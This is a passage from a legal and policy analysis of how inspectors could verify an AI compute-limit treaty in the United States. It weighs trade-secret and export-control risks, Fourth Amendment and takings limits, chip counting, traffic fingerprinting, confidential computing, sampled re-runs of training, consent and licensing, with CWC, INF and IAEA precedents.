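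AI companies have more in common with the drug makers. Much of their value is in a few unreleased products that a thief could reproduce. An AI treaty could copy the CWC's incentive by restricting trade with countries that don't join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes allowing only countries with certified AI regulation to import the most advanced chips. But that threat would put less pressure on the United States than on most countries, because American companies design the leading chips.

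### When the evidence is also the secret

A chemical inspector can often check a plant for banned chemicals without learning how it makes its product. The inspector takes a sample, and an instrument compares its contents with a library of those chemicals. The software can hide everything except a match. If a sample from a pesticide plant produces no match, the inspector learns that it contains no nerve agent but almost nothing about the pesticide.

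An AI inspection can come close to this when the treaty limits something countable. The managed-access tools would help an inspector who only counted chips or checked job records, but each has a weakness:

| Tool | Use in a data center | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shrouds | Hide the network layout but leave chips' serial numbers visible | Racks look the same whatever they compute |
| Logging off computers | Protects code on employees' screens during a chip count | Removes the evidence if the dispute is about a training run |
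| Yes-or-no analysis | Software reports only whether a run exceeded the FLOP limit | Inspectors must trust the software and the records behind it |
| Selection by inspectors | Inspectors pick which jobs to check | Checking what a job really did may expose its code |
| Fewer inspectors | Only one person reads sensitive files | One person is enough to leak them |

Random selection is the most promising. Take the 50,000-chip data center in Texas from the worked case. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 700,000 chip-hours, and the building supplies 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the run accounts for about 1.9% of the total. Suppose inspectors picked 200 chip-hours at random and asked which job each belonged to. The chance of hitting the run at least once would be:

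1 − (1 − 0.0195)^200 ≈ 98%

The inspectors would expect to select the run about four times. For each job they selected, they would need to see only how many chips it had used and for how long. But the method depends on honest records. If the company had split the run into dozens of jobs with innocent-sounding names, the inspectors would have to look at the code or rerun part of the work to find out.

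Rules about the purpose of a program are much harder to check this way. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". Their conclusion that neither computing time nor model weights are "amenable to inspections or ceilings" goes too far for computing time, which leaves records that inspectors can sample. But they are right about uses, and their point applies equally to the finer rules in whole-lab inspection. To tell whether an experiment was permitted safety work or forbidden research on making AI more capable, an inspector would have to understand the experiment, which would mean learning the secret.

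The loss is worse for an AI company because model weights can be copied. An inspector who memorized the layout of a chemical plant would give a competitor a head start, but the competitor would still have to build a plant. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and a copy performs as well as the original. The owner may not notice the theft, because it still has the model.

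Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access a country needs to trust a rival also reveals the rival's weaknesses. Daley thinks AI makes this worse, because better analytical software would help inspectors both catch violations and infer secrets from the data they collect. Power readings that seem harmless today might later reveal how a company organizes its AI training. A confidentiality rule for AI would therefore have to limit how long inspectors keep raw readings and what analysis they may run on them.

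### Reading code as an export

A foreign inspector may create a legal problem just by viewing a company's code. Under the Commerce Department's export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Letting the person see it can count as a release. If the training code were controlled, showing it to a Chinese official in San Francisco would be an export to China, and the company might need a license. The rules exempt code that the company has already published, and they do not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons.

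It is uncertain how much of an AI company's information is subject to export controls. The government dropped a 2025 rule that would have expressly covered the weights of the most advanced models. But in June 2026, according to Dodge and Hochberg, the Commerce Department instructed Anthropic to treat its most recent models as export-controlled. They call the instruction's wording very vague and say it was unclear whether the controls covered the models, their use, or both. Anthropic temporarily withdrew the models from public release.

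Safety tests can raise the same issue. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, warns that if a model produces instructions for modifying a pathogen during a test, a company may need a license to share the results with a foreign member of the testing team. The State Department's separate rules for military technology are stricter. An inspector checking whether a model is dangerous could therefore run into export law sooner than one who only counts chips.

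The government could solve this fairly easily, since it writes the export rules. Those rules already include an exception for OPCW inspections, and an AI treaty would need a similar one. Without one, a company that cooperated with inspectors might break the law. But the exception would be politically awkward, because it would let Chinese officials read information that the government forbids American companies to sell to Chinese customers.

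### Whether the secrets would leak anyway

Choussat and Khoja respond to most of these worries by arguing that giving inspectors wide access "wouldn't represent much of a change from the status quo", because a determined government can already get the same information. Employees change jobs, publish research and announce breakthroughs on internal chat systems. Foreign agents can bribe or coerce them. Hackers can get in through flaws in networking software or through spyware hidden in hardware before delivery.

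There is good evidence that AI companies are vulnerable. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of the RAND Corporation's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Stopping the most capable states would require the fifth level. Companies have had two years to improve since then. In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure to benefit companies linked to the Chinese state, according to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*.

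This shows that China can steal some secrets, but Choussat and Khoja need a stronger claim. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) accuses China of both direct theft and distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a better one by using its answers. If Chinese companies could easily obtain American weights, they would have much less reason to distill. This suggests that China has not stolen all the secrets, although Chinese spies might have stolen weights and kept them from Chinese companies.

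A spy also works under worse conditions than an inspector would. He takes what he can reach, often has no one to explain it, and risks prison, as Ding did. An inspector in a whole-lab inspection could search every code repository and question the engineers who wrote the code. If he had an OPCW inspector's immunity, he could also go home without fear of arrest.

American law also treats theft and disclosure differently. A stolen secret is still a trade secret, and its owner can sue anyone who knowingly uses it. If the government makes a company reveal the secret to a rival state that has no duty to protect it, the company may lose that right, and the government may owe the company compensation. To argue that the secret would have leaked anyway, the government would have to show that the rival already had it or was about to get it, which might require the government to reveal its own intelligence.

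The argument also weakens as security improves. If companies reached RAND's fifth security level, inspectors might be the easiest way to steal their secrets. Choussat and Khoja expect that a slowdown would give the two countries time to develop more sophisticated verification methods, so whole-lab inspection need not be permanent. Their case gives companies little reason to consent. It is most persuasive in an emergency, when a president might decide that the danger from AI outweighs the loss of some companies' secrets.

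## Verification methods that show inspectors less

Engineers have proposed ways to check a company's claims without letting inspectors read its code or copy its models. A machine examines the sensitive material, and the inspector receives only a count, a fingerprint or a yes-or-no answer. If these methods work, they would protect trade secrets better than an inspector's promise of confidentiality. They help less with Fourth Amendment objections, because most of them require someone to attach a device to a private company's equipment or make the company run approved software on it.

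### Counting and sealing chips

The least intrusive method is an inventory of chips. The company submits a list of serial numbers and a map of its racks, and inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list. Seals and cameras then show whether anyone moves the chips. Inspectors learn how many chips the company has and where they are, but nothing about what the chips compute.

Chips whose work inspectors could not confirm would stay off, as under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals and conclude that this rule would keep monitored sites controllable even if dangerous training came to need far fewer chips. They are less hopeful about hidden sites. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies, and at least hundreds of thousands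 of the rest have no known owner.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls on-site counts an established and highly effective method, but a determined cheat can fool a visitor. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines run, and preferably verify the sampled chips' identity using their built-in cryptographic keys.

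Two other checks don't require a visit to the facility. An inspectorate could pick a few chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby office. Trusted servers could also time how long a chip takes to answer a signed message, which sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that such a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported chips, but not on chips that stay in the United States.

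Chip counts are weak trade secrets, so a company loses little by revealing them. Compulsory entry to count chips is still a search, but an administrative warrant should be easy to get. A demand to ship chips is a seizure rather than a search, because the owner has to give up its property for several days. Lending the owner replacement chips, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would leave it little compensation to claim.

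### Power meters and network fingerprints

Inspectors could measure the chips' power use to learn what the chips are doing. An accurate account of a data center's work might need a sensor for every chip, which Baker and colleagues estimate would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text answers to customers but not the heavy traffic of a large training run. Inspectors would examine cables and networking equipment, not code, and the method would probably work with existing technology. However, the limits might also block image and video services, and developers are learning to train models with less communication between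 chips. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

A more ambitious design would record everything that enters or leaves a data center without showing it to the inspector. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on the outside connections that calculates hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short string that changes if the data change but does not reveal the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the company keeps the traffic. The inspector can later pick hashes at random and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting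 it.

Nobody has tested the device in a real data center, though a demonstration should need only a small team of engineers for a few months. The main known weakness is that a company could hide information in the wording of its model's answers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a company could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data center with 200,000 chips in under three days.

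The hashes would reveal almost nothing of value to a competitor. But installing the device without consent would probably be a search under *Jones*, as installing a power meter would be. Who owns the device matters for a takings claim. In *Loretto*, the cable-box case, the Supreme Court distinguished a cable company's equipment from smoke detectors that the law requires landlords to provide. Congress could reduce the risk of a taking by requiring AI companies to buy and own approved devices instead of accepting the inspectorate's.

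Customers might object too. The design requires the company to keep what its users type for as long as the agreement specifies, and a challenge could send their conversations to the checking facility. After *Chatrie*, a court might well treat that as a search of the customer.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, which cloud providers offer to keep customers' data private, could also hide a company's model from inspectors. The chip encrypts its memory and signs a hash of the software it runs, using a key that depends on secrets built in at the factory. Two parties who distrust each other can check the signature, load their encrypted material and receive only the result.

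*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test in which Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, and an outside evaluator supplied secret safety questions. Both went into a protected area on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so the evaluator never received the weights and Google never saw the questions. The protection adds less than 5% to the computing needed. Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

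The test required more trust than rival governments are likely to have in each other. The evaluator could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own service verified the chip's signature. The test also covered one small model, whereas a large training run uses thousands of chips.

Under a treaty, the chips would sign a record of the code and data that produced a model, and an approved program would report whether the run had exceeded the limit. The company would have the chips in its own building, so physical tampering is a serious concern. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend toward making confidential computing faster even when that weakens its resistance to physical attack. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security hardware. Nvidia documents confidential computing for its H100 and B200 chips, but *Beyond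 Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered it through their programming interfaces.

If the hardware stayed secure, the weights would stay secret and the company would have little reason to claim a taking of its trade secrets. The government might even argue that running a program that returns only a yes-or-no answer is not a search. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that a trained dog's sniff of luggage is not a search, because it reveals only whether drugs are present. But a company forced to run the program would have the better argument, because the program would open its files, while a dog smells only the air outside a bag. The Court also held in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) that police carried out a search when they brought a dog onto a suspect's porch, because they had intruded on his property.

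But the method would make it easier to write a valid warrant. A judge could attach the exact program to the warrant, and the chip's signature would show that nothing else had run. That would also answer Justice Jackson's objection in *Chatrie*.

### Re-running parts of a training record

Inspectors can also check a company's account of a training run by repeating some of it:

1. During training, the company regularly saves the weights, along with the data and settings it used between saves.
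2. It gives the inspectors hashes of these records at the time, so that it cannot rewrite them later.
3. The inspectors choose parts of the run at random.
4. A data center that both sides trust repeats those parts and reports whether the results match.

The inspectors learn whether the company described the run truthfully and how much computing it took. They don't see the code, data or weights, but copies of them have to leave the company's premises. Baker and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the inspecting side would supply and secure the chips, while the inspected side would control what left the building. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center that the countries would build and guard together.

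Sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a company divided a run of 10^24 FLOP into 10,000 equal parts and inspectors repeated 100 of them. That would take 10^22 FLOP, or about seven hours on 1,000 H100 chips at the speed assumed in the Texas case. If the company had faked 5% of the parts, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

This works only if the comparison can expose fake records. Repeating a training run may reproduce the original only approximately, so inspectors would have to allow some margin of error, and a company might invent records that fall within it. Re-running also can't reveal work the company never declared, so inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours. Harack and colleagues think that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computing but could after five years of serious effort.

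Re-running allows time for legal review, which the other methods mostly do not. Once inspectors hold the hashes, a company can still destroy its records but cannot change them undetected. A court could therefore spend weeks hearing an objection without the company secretly altering the evidence, and the company would get the opportunity *Patel* requires to contest the demand.

The trusted data center concentrates the danger to trade secrets in one place. A break-in there could expose several companies' models at once, and it might be impossible to show that an inspector was responsible. An AI statute should therefore extend the Implementation Act's help with the burden of proof to leaks from any facility the treaty requires companies to use.

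### Devices that enforce limits

The most intrusive devices would stop forbidden work as well as report it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that sees all data going in and out. The second processors could combine their records into a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" without giving the exact number. They could also block a run that broke the rules. Opening the case would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

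The processor might also stop the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months. The chip's owner or a group of governments could set the rules. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but warn that early ones may compromise on security. A device that only reports is easier to build. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that the device's casing need only show signs of tampering, not withstand it.

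A reporting device would also cause fewer legal problems than one that disables chips. Shutting down a company's chips deprives it of their use, and destroying them by mistake gives it a strong claim for compensation. The company would normally be entitled to notice and a hearing before the government deprived it of property, but an automatic cutoff allows neither. If China could withhold approval for an update, Yoo's objection about unappointed officials would also apply.

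Congress would have a stronger legal position if it required the device in new chips before their sale, as it requires safety equipment in cars. Buyers would then know the terms in advance, as Monsanto did after 1978, but companies that already own chips bought them without that notice.

### Whether human inspectors would be quicker and surer

One argument against waiting for better devices is that few are ready. Scher and Thiergart argued in November 2024 that inspectors' access can often replace immature technology. For example, an inspector who reads the code running on a chip can classify the work without years of engineering research. Scher and Thiergart's time estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they have low confidence in most of those estimates.

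| Method | Scher and Thiergart: time to design and deploy | Ansari: readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and counting chips | Could start immediately | Deployable now |
| Power and network sensors | 1–3 years | Power meters deployable now for rough detection |
| Confidential computing | 1–4 years | Needs research and development |
| Re-running training records | At least 2 years | Needs research and development |
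| Enforcement devices | 2–5 years | Needs research and development |

Ansari also cites an estimate that, once chipmakers had developed enforcement features, they would need another four years to put them into enough chips. Harack and colleagues think separate devices outside the chip might take only months.

The critics are right about speed, and they are right that a hardware flaw can be harder to fix than a bad inspection. An inspectorate can replace an unreliable inspector, but a security flaw built into a chip may be permanent. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

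It is less clear that human inspectors would be more reliable than monitoring devices. Inspectors cannot watch every chip all the time, and the Super Micro case shows how a visual check can fail. For a cap on FLOP, the best early arrangement would combine inspectors and devices. Inspectors would count chips, seal racks, and check meters and network limits, all without reading code.

Choussat and Khoja's finer rules would still require inspectors to read code until someone wrote a test precise enough for a program to apply. Congress could at least end inspectors' access to code once an approved device can perform the same check.

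## Access by consent, licence and contract

Inspectors need no warrant if someone with authority over the place consents to their entry. The government can ask for consent on the day of the inspection, negotiate the details in advance, or make consent a condition of a license, contract or subsidy. American law limits how much pressure the government may put on a company to agree.

### Who can consent in a data center

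A data center can have a landlord that owns the building, an operator that runs it, a cloud provider that owns the servers and customers that rent them. Each can usually consent only to a search of what it controls. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a house he had rented out. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), it held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. But someone who shares access to a place, or control over it, can usually consent to a search of it.

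In *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), two people shared a computer but protected their files with separate passwords. A federal appeals court held that one could not consent to a search of the other's files. On the same principle, a cloud provider could probably let inspectors into its server halls but could not consent to a search of a customer's encrypted job.

| Who agrees | What the consent probably covers | What it probably does not cover |
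|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Shared corridors, loading docks, the landlord's own meters | Rooms and locked cages rented to others |
| Operator | Its own halls, power and cooling equipment | Customers' servers in locked cages |
| Cloud provider | Its chips and its usage records | The contents of customers' encrypted jobs |
| Customer | Its own code, data and logs | Other customers' files |

The Implementation Act has a looser consent requirement than these cases. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, consent from either the owner or the operator, occupant or agent in charge is enough. Read literally, this provision would let a landlord admit chemical inspectors to a tenant's laboratory. The Fourth Amendment would still protect the tenant, so an AI statute should require consent from whoever controls the particular room, machine or file.

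The scope of consent depends on what a reasonable person would have understood from the conversation. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a driver agreed to let an officer search his car for drugs, and the Court held that his consent covered a closed paper bag on the floor. A company that agreed to a chip count would not have agreed to let anyone read its code. If it agreed to a search for forbidden training runs, inspectors could more plausibly claim permission to open files.

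Consent must also be voluntary. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman let officers into her house after they told her they had a warrant, and the Court held that giving in to a claim of legal authority is not consent. A data center manager's consent could be invalid for the same reason if officials told him that the treaty obliged him to open the doors.

A company can normally withdraw its consent partway through an inspection. The Ninth Circuit made an exception for airport screening in *United States v. Aukai* (2007), because terrorists could otherwise test the checkpoints and walk away. But the court reasoned that screening is a lawful administrative search, which does not depend on consent. Congress could probably ban withdrawal only for inspections that would be lawful without the company's consent.

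### Agreeing the details in advance

A facility agreement sets out how inspectors will treat a particular site. For chemical plants, the US government negotiates the agreement with the OPCW. Section 6722 of the U.S. Code requires one for every inspected Schedule 2 plant, unless the owner and the OPCW's Technical Secretariat agree that it is unnecessary. For a Schedule 3 plant, the government must conclude one if the owner asks.

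Each agreement must list the areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples that inspectors may examine, and those they may not. It must also cover notice and timing. The government has to tell the owner before work on the agreement begins. The owner may then help prepare the American position and, as far as practicable, watch the negotiations.

A facility agreement "may not in any way limit" the owner's right to withhold consent, so a company that has negotiated one could still turn inspectors away. The agreement makes refusal less likely by removing surprises, and it would give a judge a precise description to copy into a warrant. An AI developer could use one to specify which racks inspectors may count, which logs they may read and in which room. Settling these points in advance would matter a great deal under the draft AI agreement's 24-hour deadline.

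Owners may also care which American officials accompany the inspectors. The Implementation Act requires an FBI agent at nearly every inspection but bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. A chemical company therefore does not risk an environmental or workplace safety inspection by agreeing to an arms-control one. An AI statute could similarly exclude officials who enforce competition or consumer law. A company that feared a criminal case would find the FBI agent harder to accept.

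### Consent as a condition of a license, contract or subsidy

A company that wants something from the government may agree in advance to inspections. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), an engineer with Navy contracts for experimental work had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts. Federal agents used the accounts to show that he had overcharged. The Supreme Court held that he had voluntarily given up his privacy in the records of those contracts, though it later vacated the judgment on another ground.

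The unconstitutional-conditions doctrine restricts such bargains. The government generally may not withhold a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. Courts are more likely to uphold a condition that is connected to the benefit. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Court let New York stop welfare payments to a mother who refused a caseworker's home visit, partly because the state had an interest in how the money was helping her child.

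The Court was stricter in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups to fight HIV abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because it controlled the groups' beliefs outside the funded program. That was a First Amendment case, but a court could apply similar reasoning to searches. If the government subsidized a data center in Ohio, it could probably require inspections there, but it would have a weaker case for inspecting the company's laboratory in San Francisco.

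When a permit condition affects property, the Court asks whether the condition is connected to the harm the permitted activity might cause and roughly proportional to it. *Cedar Point* applied that test to access for government inspectors. A license to train very large models could therefore require a FLOP count with fairly little legal risk, because the count measures the licensed activity. A license that required access to every employee's messages would be much harder to defend.

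The federal government could also require inspections in leases of its own land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centers. But such leases would not bind companies that build on private land, and the draft agreement needs to cover those companies too.

Congress has largely barred the government from using contracts and benefits to secure access for chemical weapons inspections. Section 6712 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code forbids requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right "for any purpose related to" the Chemical Weapons Convention as a condition of a federal contract or "any benefit". Congress repeated the ban for contractors in procurement law, but it let agencies check that they are performing their contracts.

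Section 6712 would not apply to an AI treaty, because it covers only the CWC and the Implementation Act. If Congress copied it for AI, the main uncertainty would be whether a license is a "benefit". A company would argue that it is, because a license lets the company earn money. The government could reply that a license condition requiring only reasonable inspections does not require anyone to waive a right, because the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. Congress could avoid this dispute by defining "benefit".

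### Nuclear licensees

Licensing can secure broad access for inspectors, as it does at nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors Scher and colleagues cite, requires a plant to give them rent-free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

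The Commission also requires licensees to cooperate with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when the agency selects their plants for inspection, so an American license can cover international inspectors as well as domestic ones. This arrangement would be harder to apply to AI companies, which built their businesses without licenses. A nuclear inspector also learns relatively little that a competitor could use, since many reactors share well-known designs.

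### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The United States once allowed Soviet inspectors to live beside a private weapons plant. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It also let each side monitor the gates of one missile factory in the other country for 13 years. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, while the Soviets watched the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned missiles.

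Each side could station up to 30 inspectors. The first Soviet inspectors reached Utah in the summer of 1988. They could patrol the plant's perimeter, weigh and measure departing vehicles, and look inside any that were large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage. They had no general right to enter the buildings, where Hercules went on making motors for missiles that the treaty allowed. Russian inspectors continued the work after the Soviet Union collapsed, until the monitoring period ended in 2001.

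Hercules depended on military business and cooperated, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused. The case shows that an American company can tolerate a hostile government's inspectors for years if they stay outside and look for something large. It gives much less support to whole-lab inspection, because those inspectors would go inside and read what is there.

A similar arrangement for AI could put foreign inspectors at a data center's gate to count the chips trucked in and out, but they could not see a model leaving over a cable. The traffic-fingerprinting device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would monitor data roughly as the Utah scales monitored trucks, if the company agreed to have it installed.

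### The 2006 law on nuclear inspections

Congress returned to international inspections in December 2006, when it passed a law to implement the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors access to more places and information. The IAEA calls visits under the protocol "complementary access" and normally gives at least 24 hours' notice, the same notice period as in the draft AI agreement.

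The 2006 law copies the 1998 Act's consent rule and most of its limits on what inspectors may examine, but the two laws differ on what happens if consent is refused. Under the 2006 law, an administrative warrant is then enough, even if the IAEA wants to visit because of a doubt about that particular site.

The government's application must show either that a neutral plan led to the site or that specific evidence gives probable cause to believe the site's required reports are wrong or incomplete. These are the two grounds from *Barlow's*. An AI statute could adopt the same wording, with an incomplete chip register or an unreported training run as the violation.

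The law also covers the IAEA's shortest-notice visits, when inspectors already at a nuclear site ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice or less. Officials may then enter without consent or a warrant, "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". This leaves the constitutional question to the courts. Drafters of an AI inspection law should not rely on similar wording, because nuclear sites are already licensed and have been inspected for years. If a court held that an AI site needed a warrant, a two-hour deadline would leave little time to get one.

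### Inspectors in American AI companies today

American AI companies already let outsiders examine their models, mostly by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a Commerce Department institute test new models. President Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the order was described as a voluntary collaboration. According to PPC Land, the final order cut the review period to 30 days from the 90 proposed in an earlier draft.

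In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It too is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company can leave such arrangements whenever it likes, so none of them would reassure a treaty partner for long.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and he later made this one of five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has committed to this and has begun working with such evaluators. "Employee-like access" resembles the nuclear rule, but a nuclear plant that shuts its inspector out can lose its license, while Anthropic would only be breaking its own promise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the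 Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Two bills would go further. One is a draft that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress and that Politico published in October. The other, its main rival, is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill from July.

| | Anthropic's leaked draft | FRONTIER Act |
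|---|---|---|
| Training computation that brings a model under the bill | 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Who evaluates | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Private verifiers whom the department licenses, for the largest developers |
| How often | Periodically | At least every six months |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can halt a model | A court, for 45 days | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days at first |

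Details of the leaked draft come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, because they were too new to put into policy language. Mowshowitz quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

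Neither bill, as written, would enforce the draft agreement. The agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, so every model the bills cover would be illegal under it. To enforce it, Congress would have to extend the inspections to much smaller training runs.

The FRONTIER Act's access rules would be a useful model. The bill would require the largest developers to give their verifier prompt access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs. These developers could impose security rules if the rules were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets. The bill would also require annual audits of a wider group of developers, who could restrict note-taking and copying and make auditors read documents on company premises.

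A company that refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could sue for an injunction. Like the mine-inspection law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Dewey*, the bill does not authorize the verifier to force its way in. The fine might not deter a large company, since the model in the earlier compensation example earned $300 million a month, or about $10 million a day.

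The company would choose its own verifier, but a court could still treat the verifier as the government's agent, because the statute would compel access and the government could demand the unredacted report and supporting materials. *Patel* would then entitle the company to contest a demand before being penalized for refusing it. If fines accumulated during the lawsuit, a court might find that opportunity inadequate. Congress could fix this by starting the fines only after a judge had ruled.

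The bill is not close to a vote. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Some states may act sooner. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal to require independent evaluations every four months, on which Anthropic and other large technology companies disagree. The FRONTIER Act would override new state rules of that kind, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

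### American inspectors reporting to an international body

Congress could have federal inspectors carry out inspections under an AI treaty and send only their conclusions to the international body. The Trade Secrets Act would bind the inspectors, no foreign official would read controlled code, and Yoo's objection to unappointed officials would mostly no longer apply. The inspectors would still need consent or a warrant.

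China would have good reason to refuse, because it would be relying on US government employees to check their own government's compliance. The United States would hardly accept a Chinese official's word that a Chinese laboratory had obeyed the treaty, either. Private verifiers chosen by the companies they inspect would be no more convincing. Nuclear inspections give little support for relying on a country's own inspectors, since the IAEA uses countries' accounts of their nuclear material but checks them with independent measurements.

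The two countries could instead divide the work. Chinese inspectors could pick the 200 random chip-hours in the earlier sampling example, about four of which would belong to a forbidden run, and American inspectors could read the records. China could then have a random share of the answers rechecked at a neutral facility. If the Americans had lied about all four, the chance of exposing at least one lie would be:

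- 59% if the facility rechecked 40 of the 200;
- 94% if it rechecked 100.

The Chinese inspectors would never see the code themselves, but the company would have to let copies of some records leave the building. If it refused, American officials would need a warrant for those copies. China would also have to trust the hashes that show nobody had altered the copies.

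## National exceptions and reciprocity

American and Chinese inspectors could share the work of inspecting AI facilities only if neither government could turn the other's inspectors away at will. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act gives the President roughly that power over chemical inspections. It also bars chemical samples from leaving the country and caps some routine inspections at 20 a year. The cap comes from the treaty, but the President's power to refuse inspections and the ban on sending samples abroad conflict with inspectors' rights under the treaty. If Congress copied those two limits for AI, China could claim the same exceptions.

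### How the three limits compare with the treaty

Section 6727 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title allows the President to deny a request to inspect any American facility after finding that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. It covers both routine and challenge inspections. It does not require the President to give reasons or offer inspectors an alternative to entry. Its only restraint is its opening phrase, which requires a denial to be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons.

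The treaty does not let a president deny an inspection on security grounds. A country facing a challenge inspection may shield sensitive equipment through managed access, but it must allow some access unless the Executive Council has voted to stop the inspection. Paragraph 41 allows for constitutional obligations, but a president's judgment about security is not one. Denying a challenge inspection under section 6727 would therefore probably breach the treaty, even though domestic law permits it. Under the general law of treaties, a country cannot excuse a breach by citing its own statutes.

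The sample rule in section 6724 forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The treaty gives preference to on-site analysis but lets inspectors send samples elsewhere if they think it necessary, in which case at least two OPCW-approved laboratories must test them. These samples can come from chemical plants, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The United States could offer approved laboratories on its own soil, but under the treaty the OPCW's Director-General chooses which laboratories to use.

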